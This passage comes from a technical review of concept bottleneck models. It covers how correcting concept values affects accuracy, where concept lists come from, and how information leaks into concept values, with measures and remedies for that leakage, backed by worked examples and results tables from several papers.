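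They simulated such corrections by copying the true values from the dataset. For the knee task, they ranked the concepts by how much correcting each one helped on separate data, then corrected them in that order. Correcting two of the ten reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model, whose predictor had learned from true concept values, was slightly less accurate than the others before any correction but the most accurate once all ten concepts were corrected.

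A joint model with λ = 0.01 became slightly less accurate when given the true knee concepts. Its task loss had outweighed its concept loss, so its concept values did not match their names well enough for corrections to help. Koh and colleagues had chosen the same λ for the bird dataset, so a setting that works for one dataset may fail on another.

For birds, the researchers corrected related concepts together, since someone who looks at a wing reports its colour rather than answering a separate question about each possible colour. They corrected only visible parts, and a large gain took several groups of corrections. No radiologists or birdwatchers took part in either test, and the results are optimistic about human help because the corrections were always right.

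### Hard and soft concept values

A hard concept value is 0 or 1, while a soft value is a probability or the logit it is computed from. Suppose the encoder gives "yellow breast" a logit of 0.2 in one photograph and 4.0 in another. The probabilities are 0.55 and 0.98, but the hard value is 1 for both, so the predictor receives the same input for a near guess as for a confident prediction. Soft values preserve the difference but leave more room for leakage.

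Logits and probabilities also behave differently in training. The joint bird model in the table above passed logits to its predictor. When Koh and colleagues passed probabilities instead, the error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, perhaps because converting logits to probabilities compresses large differences and makes training harder. But corrections worked better with probabilities, since a person can enter 0 or 1 instead of having to choose a logit to stand for "present".

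*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) repeated the comparison on the same bird data with a different network. Joint training reached 78.8% accuracy with logits and 75.4% with probabilities, and the logit version also got slightly more concepts right. Independent training reached 77.5% and sequential training 75.4%. The latter two were nearly equal in Koh's experiment, so neither is reliably more accurate. Because independent training better protects the concepts' meaning, it is a reasonable first choice when faithfulness matters most.

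### The predictor, and one bird from start to finish

A linear predictor gives exact concept attributions, as the previous section showed, but it may improve less when people correct the concept values. Koh and colleagues replaced the nonlinear knee predictor with a linear one and found similar accuracy before correction but less improvement from correcting concepts. They could not explain this. Perhaps the severity grade depends on combinations of signs, which a weighted sum cannot express.

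Many later models use a sparse linear predictor, in which most weights are exactly zero. The builder adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the task loss, so training keeps only the weights that reduce the task loss by more than they add to the penalty. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) kept 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. In one example, their model recognised a red-headed woodpecker mainly by "a red head", but also by the absence of "a rosy breast".

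This version of that prediction uses invented numbers. The encoder produces a logit for each concept. The model rescales each logit by subtracting the concept's average logit over the training photographs and dividing by the standard deviation. For "a red head", the logit is 3.0, the average −1.0 and the standard deviation 2.0, so the rescaled value is (3.0 + 1.0)/2.0 = 2.0. The predictor then multiplies each rescaled value by a weight for each species.

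| Concept | Rescaled value | Red-headed woodpecker | Downy woodpecker | Rose-breasted grosbeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a red head | 2.0 | 1.5 × 2.0 = 3.0 | 0 × 2.0 = 0 | 0 × 2.0 = 0 |
| black-and-white wings | 1.0 | 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8 | 1.2 × 1.0 = 1.2 | 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.7 |
| a rosy breast | −1.0 | −0.6 × −1.0 = 0.6 | −0.2 × −1.0 = 0.2 | 1.6 × −1.0 = −1.6 |
| **Logit** | | **4.4** | **1.4** | **−0.9** |

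To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. This gives 94.8% for the red-headed woodpecker, 4.7% for the downy woodpecker and 0.5% for the grosbeak.

Rescaling makes corrections easy to get wrong, because zero now means "as in an average photograph", not "absent". Suppose the red patch is really part of a feeder. If we set "a red head" to zero, the red-headed woodpecker's logit drops to 1.4, which ties it with the downy woodpecker. If we instead enter a value typical of birds without red heads, say −1.5, the logit drops to −0.85 and the model predicts "downy woodpecker" with a probability of about 83%. In a real case, Oikarinen and colleagues' model misclassified a strainer as a poke bonnet, a kind of hat, and changing "a hat" from 2.70 to zero was enough to correct the error.

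### Where the concepts come from

*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes choosing and defining concepts from detecting them in the data. How people and machines divide these tasks depends on where the concepts come from.

**Expert labels.** Specialists can do both jobs, as radiologists did for the knee X-rays. Their labels have the clearest meaning, but someone must look at every training image, and some labels may still be missing. In the knee study, the radiologists had assessed most concepts only in people whose X-rays met the standard threshold for arthritis in at least one knee. The dataset that Koh and colleagues used recorded the missing entries as "absent". Koh and colleagues dropped eight of the 18 recorded concepts because they were too rare to learn.

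**Directions in a trained network.** In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) start from a trained network and leave it unchanged. For each concept, they collect 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and find the flat boundary that best separates the two groups in the network's hidden space. The direction v perpendicular to this boundary represents the concept. For a new image with hidden vector h, the concept value is (h·v)/‖v‖², and a sparse linear predictor uses the concept values to predict the label. On the bird images, Koh's method needed 20 times as many annotations to reach similar accuracy.

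The example images can come from another dataset. If the network is CLIP, which places images and text in the same space, text descriptions can replace the images. Accuracy depends heavily on the concepts. On photographs in 100 everyday categories, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with a ready-made list of 170 concepts, and to 60.0% with concepts from text. With eight medical concepts, the method nearly matched the original network on one set of skin lesions, scoring 0.947 against 0.963 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say it also matched the original on a second set, but it scored 0.736 there against the original's 0.821, a considerable loss.

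Oikarinen and colleagues built their list of concepts by asking GPT-3, a language model, for the most important features of each class, the things most often seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They removed entries that were too long, too close to a class name, duplicates of others or apparently missing from the images. They then used CLIP to score how well each image matched each remaining phrase, and trained the encoder to produce values that rose and fell with those scores. Nobody labelled any concepts, and the whole process took at most 20 hours on one graphics processor, even for ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

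A language model that has not seen the images can propose useless concepts. For skin lesions, one list included "warm to the touch" and "medical report". Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using existing expert labels in fields such as medicine, where CLIP is weak.

**Concepts extracted from the network.** In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (ICLR 2026), De Santis, Tong and colleagues look for concepts that a trained network already uses. A sparse autoencoder splits the network's activations into features. GPT-4.1 proposes a name for each feature based on ten images that strongly activate it and ten that don't. It then labels the named concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images, and the researchers train a new concept encoder on these labels.

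De Santis and colleagues do not use the autoencoder's features directly as the bottleneck, because they regard each name as only a hypothesis about its feature. Retraining on labels ties each value to its name. It also makes the explanation describe the new model rather than the original network, which may have combined the same features differently.

Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $45 for the 278 bird concepts and $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts. GPT-4.1 labelled images in grids of 25 because labelling them one at a time would have raised the ImageNet labelling bill from $370 to $9,250. On the bird data, its labels agreed with the human labels 69.5% of the time when it used grids and 74.0% when it saw one image at a time. Both figures understate its accuracy because the human labels are noisy too.

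The labeling method can matter more than the choice of concepts. An earlier method, VLG-CBM, searches for each concept only in images of the classes its list pairs with that concept. De Santis and colleagues replaced its concepts with nonsense such as "bird pizza", and it still came close to the ordinary network's accuracy using one or two concepts per prediction. If a concept can be marked present in only one species, it effectively serves as that species' label. When they searched for every concept in every image, accuracy dropped sharply with both nonsense and real concepts.

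Schmalwasser and colleagues tested how well concepts keep their meaning when their labels are easy to obtain. They used artificial images of coloured, textured shapes, for which the true concepts are known. When they learned concept directions from images in a different visual style, the model classified every shape correctly, but only 77% of its concept values were right. Accuracy fell to 21% when they replaced the trained predictor with the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes, because the trained predictor had learned to compensate for concepts that did not match their names. With labels from CLIP, the model still classified 99% of the shapes correctly, but only 56% of its concept values were right.

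In the same experiment, flipping a quarter of the true labels at random did little harm, and 98% of the concept values were still correct. Random mistakes average out in training, but systematic ones, such as marking "boat" wherever there is water, do not. Anyone using machine-made labels should therefore check a sample by hand and look for patterns in the errors as well as counting them.

### What a bottleneck costs in accuracy now

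An accuracy figure means little without the number of concepts behind each prediction. De Santis and colleagues rank the contributions to a logit by size and count how many concepts it takes to reach 95% of their total magnitude. They tune the sparsity of each method's predictor until this count averages five. Five is only an average, and the remaining contributions still affect the output, although MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026) describes this as restricting each prediction to five concepts.

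| Task | Ordinary network | Extracted concepts, about 5 per prediction | Extracted concepts, average over settings from 5 to 30 | Language-model list, about 5 per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.2% | 58.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 61.4% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% | 62.2% |

At about five concepts, the best method loses 3.0 points of accuracy on birds, 4.0 on ImageNet and 6.6 on skin lesions. The last column shows the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, who had reported 74.3% on the same birds in 2023, 2.4 points below the ordinary network. But that version used 25 to 35 weights per species, and much of its accuracy depended on small contributions from many concepts, which a reader would find hard to follow.

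These gaps are relative to the network that supplied the activations, here ResNet-18 or ResNet-50. Both are old designs, so the gap to the best current image classifiers is larger.

Two recent methods try to narrow the gap by using an unconstrained model as a teacher. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) trains the predictor to imitate the teacher's outputs without giving it any extra channel. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses the teacher to choose concepts from a large unlabelled pool. Each round uses inputs on which the teacher and bottleneck disagree to add the concept that best explains the bottleneck's failures. Its performance stays close to that of the unconstrained model on six image and two text datasets, with fewer concepts than comparable methods use. A small set is easier to inspect, although someone still has to establish what each discovered concept means.

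Sometimes a concept bottleneck model is already as accurate as an unconstrained one, as with the knee X-rays. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2025), a language model keeps proposing new concepts during training and reads their values from the data. The resulting models outperformed other interpretable models across images, text and tables, and in some settings they also outperformed unconstrained models.

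## Checking concept values for hidden information

A concept bottleneck model can be as accurate as an unconstrained network either because its concepts contain all the information needed for the task or because its concept values carry information beyond what the concept names describe. This extra information is called leakage, and the explanation looks the same with or without it.

Suppose a dataset contains two equally common species, A and B, and all the birds have black wings. The concept encoder gives "black wings" a value of 0.93 for each A and 0.97 for each B. A linear predictor can use this small gap to tell the species apart. If the logit for B is 100 times the value minus 95, it is −2 for the A birds and +2 for the B birds, so the model classifies every bird correctly, giving the right species a probability of about 88%. The explanation for either bird is "black wings: present".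 A reader would conclude that the model identified the species by its black wings, although black wings cannot distinguish these species.

The attribution still passes the agreement test, since any edit to the value changes the logit by the amount we calculate. But if someone corrects the value to 1, the true label for every bird here, the logit becomes +5 and the model answers B every time. Accuracy drops from 100% to 50% because the correction removed the hidden signal the model had been using.

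### Task leakage and inter-concept leakage

We can measure this with mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty that also defined screening off:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the species, which is 1 bit for two equally common species. The true label "black wings" is the same for every bird, so it carries 0 bits about the species. The score determines the species, so it carries 1 bit.

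Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two kinds of leakage. Task leakage is extra information about the answer. They score it for each concept as

max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

where ĉᵢ is the model's value for concept i, cᵢ is the true label and y is the correct answer. "Black wings" scores (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible. Inter-concept leakage is extra information about other concepts. It occurs when two of the model's values tell us more about each other than the two true labels do, for example if "black wings" scored slightly higher on birds with yellow breasts in a dataset where the two features were unrelated.

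With inter-concept leakage, the predictor may recover the right answer even if the value for "yellow breast" is wrong, because the value for "black wings" also carries information about the breast. This can interfere with corrections by hand, since changing the value for "yellow breast" leaves the old information in the values for other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, uses nearly the same definitions but argues that some leakage is harmless.

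### How researchers found it

Two papers from 2021 showed that leakage happens in trained models. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models on the knee X-rays with only one concept in the bottleneck, using each of the ten concepts in turn. They compared each model with a predictor that received the true value of the same concept. A single concept contains limited information about the severity of arthritis, so a model that passes on only that concept should do about as well as the predictor.

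| Training | Error in knee grade with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predictor given the true values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

With only one concept, a predictor given its true value had an error of 0.80. The joint model's error was 0.44, almost as low as with all ten concepts, so its single concept value must have encoded the severity of the arthritis itself. Sequential and independent training gave errors close to that of the predictor with the true value, so the obvious explanation was that the task loss had pushed extra information into the joint model's concept value.

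Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur even when the encoder is trained without a task loss. Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image and the model should have been right 50% of the time. They trained the encoder first, without odd or even labels, and then trained a predictor on its concept probabilities. The predictor was right 69% of the time.

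The encoder had learned to output "no" for both questions, but with more confidence for some images than for others. Its scores depended on how far an image lay from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and that distance correlated with the image's position along the main direction in which the images varied. That position alone was enough to predict whether the digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

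Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, reproduced the effect with four clusters of points on a plane, at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept was true for the upper two clusters, and the answer alternated between 0 and 1 from the bottom up, so knowing the concept did not help predict the answer. If an encoder scores each point by its height and converts the score to a probability, the four cluster centres get 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. A threshold of 0.5 gives the correct concept value for all four, but anyone who knows the pattern can work out the answer from the exact probability.

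Leakage grows when the list of concepts omits something the task needs. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data in which three independent yes-or-no concepts determined the answer, which was "yes" if at least two of them were true. They gave the bottleneck only two of the three. Those two agree half the time, and then they determine the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on the missing concept, so the highest accuracy possible from the two true labels is 75%. A network trained on the true labels reached 75%, but jointly trained bottlenecks exceeded 90% when the concept loss had a low weight. Each of the two concept values in these joint bottlenecks also partly predicted the missing concept.

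Parisini and colleagues describe how this could matter in a clinic. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. The value for "tumour grade" may then also contain information about spread, and a doctor who corrects the grade would unknowingly change that information too.

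### Adding a penalty for extra information

Since the concept loss does not penalise a value for containing more than its concept, Almudévar and colleagues add a third loss, which rewards values that can be predicted from the concept's true label alone. For yes-or-no concepts, with the settings they chose, training minimises

L_Y + βL_C + γ Σⱼ ½(mⱼ − tⱼ)².

Here mⱼ is the encoder's score for concept j, and tⱼ is a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. β weights the concept loss, and γ weights the new penalty. The encoder also adds random noise with standard deviation 1 to each score.

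In the two-species example, the scores 0.93 and 0.97 correspond to logits of 2.59 and 3.48. The penalty pulls both towards 3, which closes the gap between the species. Even before the scores move, the noise makes the species harder to tell apart. With a gap of 0.89 and noise of that size, the best guess at the species from one score is right only about 67% of the time.

To measure the effect, Almudévar and colleagues left some known factors out of the concept list. They then estimated what share of the uncertainty about those factors was removed by the model's concept values, beyond what the true concepts removed. The table gives this share as "hidden". In Shapes3D, the model has to name the shape of an object in an artificial scene, and the omitted factors are the colours of the floor and wall. CIFAR-10 consists of small everyday photographs.

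| Penalty | Shapes3D: hidden | Shapes3D: accuracy | Birds: hidden | Birds: accuracy | CIFAR-10: hidden | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.6% | 18.5% | 73.8% |
| Weak | 2.5% | 100% | 3.4% | 78.3% | 18.0% | 72.4% |
| Medium | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% | 18.1% | 70.8% |
| Strong | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% | 17.6% | 70.5% |

The penalty worked on the artificial scenes, but it removed much less hidden information on real photographs and almost none on CIFAR-10, even at its strongest. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult on varied data. The penalty did little damage to the concepts themselves. At its strongest, it reduced accuracy on the bird concepts only from 96.3% to 95.8%.

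With the weak penalty on Shapes3D, hidden information about the colours dropped to 2.5%, which seems nearly clean, but the model still named every shape correctly. The concepts themselves contain little information about shape, since the stricter models named only about 30% of shapes correctly. The concept values must therefore still have encoded the shape. The leakage figure did not include this because it measures only the factors it is computed for, which here were floor and wall colour.

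Values also retain information irrelevant to the task. On the same scenes, an ordinary concept bottleneck's values removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the camera's orientation. The penalty reduced this figure to zero at all three strengths.

### Checks a reader can run

Papers most often report concept accuracy, which is a poor measure of leakage. With a threshold of 0.5, values of 0.93 and 0.97 both count as a correct "yes", so accuracy doesn't capture any information encoded in the difference. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on artificial scenes, and both got essentially all concepts and answers right. When they replaced the concept values with the true labels, one model did as well as a predictor trained on those labels, and the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower.

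Replacing predicted concept values with the true ones is therefore a better test. If accuracy drops as more values are corrected, the predictor was relying on information that the labels do not contain. Parisini and colleagues warn that the absence of a drop proves little. A predictor may normally use leaked information and still give sensible answers when it receives clean labels.

**Estimating mutual information** is more sensitive. Parisini and colleagues compute their two scores with a nearest-neighbour method, which checks whether inputs with similar concept values share an answer more often than the true labels would lead us to expect. Both scores were close to zero for models that pass on only yes-or-no values. Across eight datasets, the correlation between task leakage and the accuracy lost when true values were substituted ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. That is decent support, but substitution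 is an imperfect standard because it misses some leakage.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate the leakage of all the values together:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

They train one classifier to predict the answer from the true labels and another to predict it from the true labels plus the model's values. They estimate the hidden information as the first classifier's average loss minus the second's. For the two black-winged species, the classifier with labels alone can only guess, so its loss is 1 bit. The classifier that also receives the model's values has a loss of 0, so the estimate is 1 bit.

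In tests on artificial data with 30 levels of built-in leakage, the estimates mostly rose and fell with the leakage, but they also depended on the type of classifier, the noise and the amount of data. Some were negative, which is impossible for a true amount of information. An imperfect classifier overstates the remaining uncertainty, so the estimate is too high if the classifier given only the labels is poor, and too low, sometimes below zero, if the other classifier is poor.

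The two approaches can disagree about the same model. Suppose "black wings" leaks only whether the breast is yellow, and "yellow breast" is also on the list. Parisini's score for "black wings" rises if breast colour helps to identify the species. Makonnen's estimate stays at zero, because both classifiers already receive the true label for "yellow breast". Suppose instead that the only information about the species is in whether two concept scores are both high or both low. Neither concept score is informative alone, so Parisini's task leakage is zero, but Makonnen's estimate includes the information they carry together.

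Parisini's score is also a difference, so a value that loses some information about its concept and picks up an equal amount from the background scores zero. Neither approach measures what information the predictor uses. Sequential and independent training produce the same encoder, so both models get the same leakage score, even though only the sequential predictor could learn from the extra information.

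**Comparing soft with hard values** tests whether the predictor does better with the exact scores than with plain yes or no. For the digits, it clearly does, but soft scores also reflect uncertainty, which can be useful. To separate this uncertainty from hidden information, Lockhart and colleagues ran the encoder many times with random neurons switched off, rounded each result to yes or no, and averaged these votes. A blurred image still gets a mixed vote, but the average loses most of the fine detail in the original score.

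| Test data | Yes or no | Averaged votes | Soft scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept says nothing about the answer | 49.5% | 49.7% | 85.6% |
| Uncertainty about the concept reveals the answer | 51.9% | 95.2% | 99.7% |
| Odd or even, with the concept's digits removed | 50.5% | 50.2% | 67.3% |

In the first and third rows, the advantage of soft scores over hard values comes from leakage. In the second row, nearly all of the advantage is legitimate, but a reader who compared only soft and hard values would have mistaken it for leakage. These tests are small and artificial. An average of votes is a graded number, so it could in principle leak information too.

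**Predicting the answer from concepts that should be irrelevant** extends the test with the missing digits to ordinary data. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) orders the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer. It trains a linear classifier to predict the answer from the least correlated concept, then from the two least correlated, and so on. It does this once with the model's values and once with the true labels. The leakage score is how much better the classifier does with the model's values, on average. Because the classifier is linear, it can miss a pattern like the four alternating clusters, which no single cut-off separates.

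A plot of one concept's values can serve the same purpose. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) examines the concept "athletic performance" in a model that sorts news articles. Its values were highest for sports articles, as they should be. But early in training, they also separated articles about food, music and technology from one another, even though athletic performance gives no reason to distinguish those topics.

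The plot and the comparison of soft with hard values require only the model's own values and the correct answers. The other checks also require true concept labels for the data. If the labels are machine-made, a value may seem to leak information because it is more accurate than its label, and the checks will miss any error that the value and label share.

### Values that do not mean their names

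A concept value can also be wrong without leaking any information. Suppose the value for "yellow breast" is 0 for every bird with a yellow breast and 1 for every bird without one. The value means the opposite of its name, but it carries exactly as much information as the true label, so measures based on mutual information would not detect the error. A predictor trained on these values would learn a weight with the opposite sign and lose no accuracy. Concept accuracy is a weak check for leakage, but it would reveal this error because it would be 0%.

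A predictor that has adapted to reversed concept values would fail when it received the true ones, even without leakage. A drop in accuracy after substituting true values is therefore not sure evidence of leakage, although Parisini and colleagues treat it as such.

Schmalwasser and colleagues found less extreme cases in post-hoc concept bottleneck models. Builders of these models often learn the concept directions from a separate set of images because the task's own images lack concept labels. The network may represent "striped" differently in photographs of fabric and in drawings of striped squares, so a direction that works for one can fail for the other. In the earlier experiment with artificial shapes, the concepts were right 98% of the time on the visual style they were learned from, but only 77% of the time on the task. Schmalwasser and colleagues stress that this kind of failure and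 leakage can each occur without the other.

The test that exposed this failure, replacing the trained predictor with the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes, can give a different result from concept accuracy. When the directions were learned from images of several objects that all shared the concept, only 70% of the yes-or-no decisions on the task were right, but the correct rule still classified 99% of the shapes correctly. The learned directions were almost parallel to the true ones, which suggests that the concepts were sound and only the cut-off between yes and no was misplaced.

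The opposite happened when an object detector, Grounding DINO, supplied the labels. Concept accuracy was 85%, but the correct rule gave the right class for only 4% of the shapes, compared with about 3% for guessing. Each shape has only one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent from most images, and a model can score well by usually predicting "absent". Reporting accuracy separately for present and absent concepts would reveal this.

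Measuring concept accuracy takes true concept labels, which builders of post-hoc models usually lack, and the other test takes a known rule. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore offer a warning sign that works without either. They train a classifier to tell the auxiliary images from the task images using the network's activations. If it is wrong in a share ε of cases, the estimated distance between the two sets is

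d = 2(1 − 2ε).

The distance d ranges from 0, when the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5), to 2, when it is always right. A theorem from domain adaptation limits the average concept error on the task to the error on the auxiliary images plus d/2 and some smaller terms. With ε at 5%, d/2 is already 0.9, and since the error cannot exceed 1, the limit is almost uninformative. The distance is more useful for ranking auxiliary sets. Its correlation with the actual error was above 0.9 across pairs of image sets, so a builder with several auxiliary sets can choose the closest. The distance may still rule out a usable set, because the two sets could differ in ways that do not affect the concept.

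### Remedies and their cost in accuracy

Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to four main causes: too little weight on the concept loss, values that can express more than the labels, missing concepts, and a predictor too simple for the task. Raising the weight of the concept loss is the easiest remedy. In their experiments, leakage fell as the weight increased but levelled off above zero, and very high weights made the model learn the task badly. Making the values uncorrelated does not solve the problem either, because uncorrelated values can still depend on each other in ways correlation does not measure. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this and could still predict each concept from the parts of the model assigned to others.

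**Hard values** remove the gap between 0.93 and 0.97 by rounding both to 1. Parisini and colleagues say that such models have no leakage by construction, provided the builder also trains the two parts independently. Rounding alone is not quite enough, because the encoder's mistakes can carry information. If the encoder misses the black wings of 30% of A birds but never those of B birds, the yes-or-no value carries about 0.17 bits about the species, and a predictor trained on these values can use that information.

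Large numbers of hard values can also describe an input in detail. Mahinpei and colleagues defined random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts for images of digits and used them to predict whether each digit was odd or even. Accuracy was 56% with one concept and 78% with 100, or 92% with 100 soft values. Rounding therefore does not make a long list of concepts meaningful.

Hard values reduce accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. Almudévar and colleagues tested ARCBM, a version of hard values that also models how concepts depend on each other. It reduced accuracy from 77.6% to 75.5% on birds and from 73.8% to 68.9% on CIFAR-10. On MPI3D, an image dataset from which they had deliberately left out relevant factors, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.2%. This drop was large because most of the ordinary model's accuracy had come from information outside its concepts.

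Independent training keeps the predictor from learning to use leaked information, because the predictor trains only on true labels. In the original experiments by Koh and colleagues, independent training did about four percentage points worse than joint training on birds, and only slightly worse on knees.

**A leakage loss** leaves the two parts to train together but penalises leakage directly. Moreau and colleagues turn Parisini's task leakage into a loss:

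([I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))².

Training needs a quantity that changes smoothly as the values change, so the mutual information is estimated by replacing each value with a small bell curve and adding the curves up. Because the difference is squared, the loss also penalizes a value for carrying less information about the answer than its true label does. The loss's weight starts at zero and grows during training, which gives the concepts time to form.

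On news articles with photographs, adding this loss reduced task leakage by 73%, while accuracy fell from 98.18% to 97.97%. Inter-concept leakage also fell, although the loss does not target it. Moreau and colleagues also replaced the linear predictor with one that learns a curve for each concept and adds up the results. This reduced leakage by 30% with almost no change in accuracy. The contributions still add up to the logit, but a reader needs a concept's curve instead of a single weight to calculate the effect of editing it.

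The next table compares their full method with independent training, using their measure of task leakage.

| Task | Unconstrained: accuracy | Independent: accuracy | Independent: leakage | Leakage loss and curves: accuracy | Leakage loss and curves: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 90.6% | 86.6% | 0.028 | 90.6% | 0.005 |
| 15 bird species, smaller network | 91.3% | 66.2% | 0.032 | 79.3% | 0.026 |
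| 15 bird species, larger network | 95.8% | 72.3% | 0.025 | 85.3% | 0.045 |

The new method is more accurate throughout, but with the larger network on birds it leaks more than independent training and its concept values are further from the labels (an error of 0.273 against 0.081). The leakage figures somewhat favour the new method, because it is trained to minimise the same quantity the comparison uses. A model could lower that quantity by spreading the information over several concept values, where a score for one concept at a time would not detect it.

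Replacing a model's concept values with the true ones tests something the leakage loss does not directly optimise. On the news articles, Moreau and colleagues found that only their model kept getting more accurate as they corrected more concepts. The independently trained model improved at first, then levelled off and declined slightly. The leakage loss therefore looks like the better choice for text classification. On birds, where the leakage loss still leaves accuracy 10 to 12 points below the unconstrained network, someone who cares most about what the concept values mean has reason to prefer independent training.

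## Handling information the concepts do not cover

Removing all leakage often makes a model much less accurate, because the list of concepts omits information the task needs and a strict bottleneck keeps that information from the predictor. A looser bottleneck lets the predictor use it without labeling it as a concept, so the named concepts no longer account for the whole output.

### How much a concept list leaves out

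A concept set is incomplete if the input contains information about the correct answer that the true concept labels lack:

I(Y; X | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | X, C) > 0.

Here, Y is the correct answer and C is the true labels. In the screening-off condition, the same symbols referred to the model's own output and concept values, so a model can satisfy that condition even if its list of concepts is very incomplete.

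*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs of 100 everyday classes in 20 groups of five. If the groups are the concepts, knowing the right group raises the chance of guessing the class from 1% to 20%. The uncertainty about the class is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, and knowing the group removes 4.32 bits, leaving 2.32. If the photograph always determines the class, I(Y; X | C) equals this remainder.

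For most real tasks we can only estimate this quantity. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a completeness score, which measures how accurately a small network can recover a model's predictions from concept scores alone. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, estimate the share of uncertainty that remains by dividing the loss of a classifier given the true concepts by the loss of one given only the class frequencies. Across 80 lists of 50 bird attributes, the share ranged from 0.60 to 0.86, so every list left most of the uncertainty about the species.

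A strict bottleneck can have low accuracy because concepts are missing or because the encoder gets the listed ones wrong. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) report figures that help separate these two causes. They kept 22 of the 112 bird concepts, and 9 of the 85 concepts for photographs of 50 kinds of animal.

| Accuracy | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
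|---|---|---|
| Linear predictor given the true labels | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Strict bottleneck with yes-or-no values | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |

On the animal data, the linear predictor would score 16 points below the ordinary network even with perfect concept values, so the concept list is too short. On the bird data, perfect values would put it 20 points above the ordinary network, and most of the strict model's shortfall comes from wrong concept values. But the bird figure overstates how useful the concepts are, because the labels describe the species and can supply information that is not in the photograph.

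### Adding concepts or accepting the loss

The most direct remedy is a longer list. *AnyBottle*, which adds concepts where the bottleneck disagrees with an unconstrained teacher, has a rule for choosing the next one. It fits the teacher's outputs as closely as possible with a weighted sum of the current concepts and calls what remains R. A candidate concept with activations cⱼ across the dataset then gets the score

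‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖,

which is high if the concept is active on the inputs where the current list falls short. The method considers only candidates that are active in parts of the input that the teacher relies on and the bottleneck does not.

The builder can also decide when to stop adding concepts by tracking the share of the teacher's variation that they reproduce, 1 − var(R)/var(Y_T), where Y_T is the teacher's output. If this share levels off at 0.8, for example, the candidate concepts probably can't capture the remaining fifth, and the builder needs better candidates. Kůr and colleagues prove a related limit for concepts extracted from a trained network. The more accurately the concepts rebuild the network's activations, the less their outputs can differ from the network's own. A person still has to check whether the predictor relies on an added concept for a sensible reason, because neither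 result shows this.

Someone who cannot extend the concept list can keep the bottleneck strict and accept lower accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues defend this choice. On animals, with 20 of the 85 concepts, their strongest leakage penalty caused a small drop in accuracy, from 91.1% to 88.7%. On MPI3D, accuracy fell to 24.9%, about as low as with hard values. They regard such a drop as a measure of the ordinary model's leakage, not as a defect. That is a reasonable diagnosis, but few people would use a model with accuracy that low. For future work, they suggest putting the missing information in a separate variable so that the concept values can stay strict.

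Such a variable is a residual channel. Madsen and colleagues kept one in their language model for the same reason. In a classifier, it usually consists of extra units that the encoder can set to any value and that the predictor uses alongside the concept values. The builder then has to show how much the output depends on these units.

### The case for benign leakage

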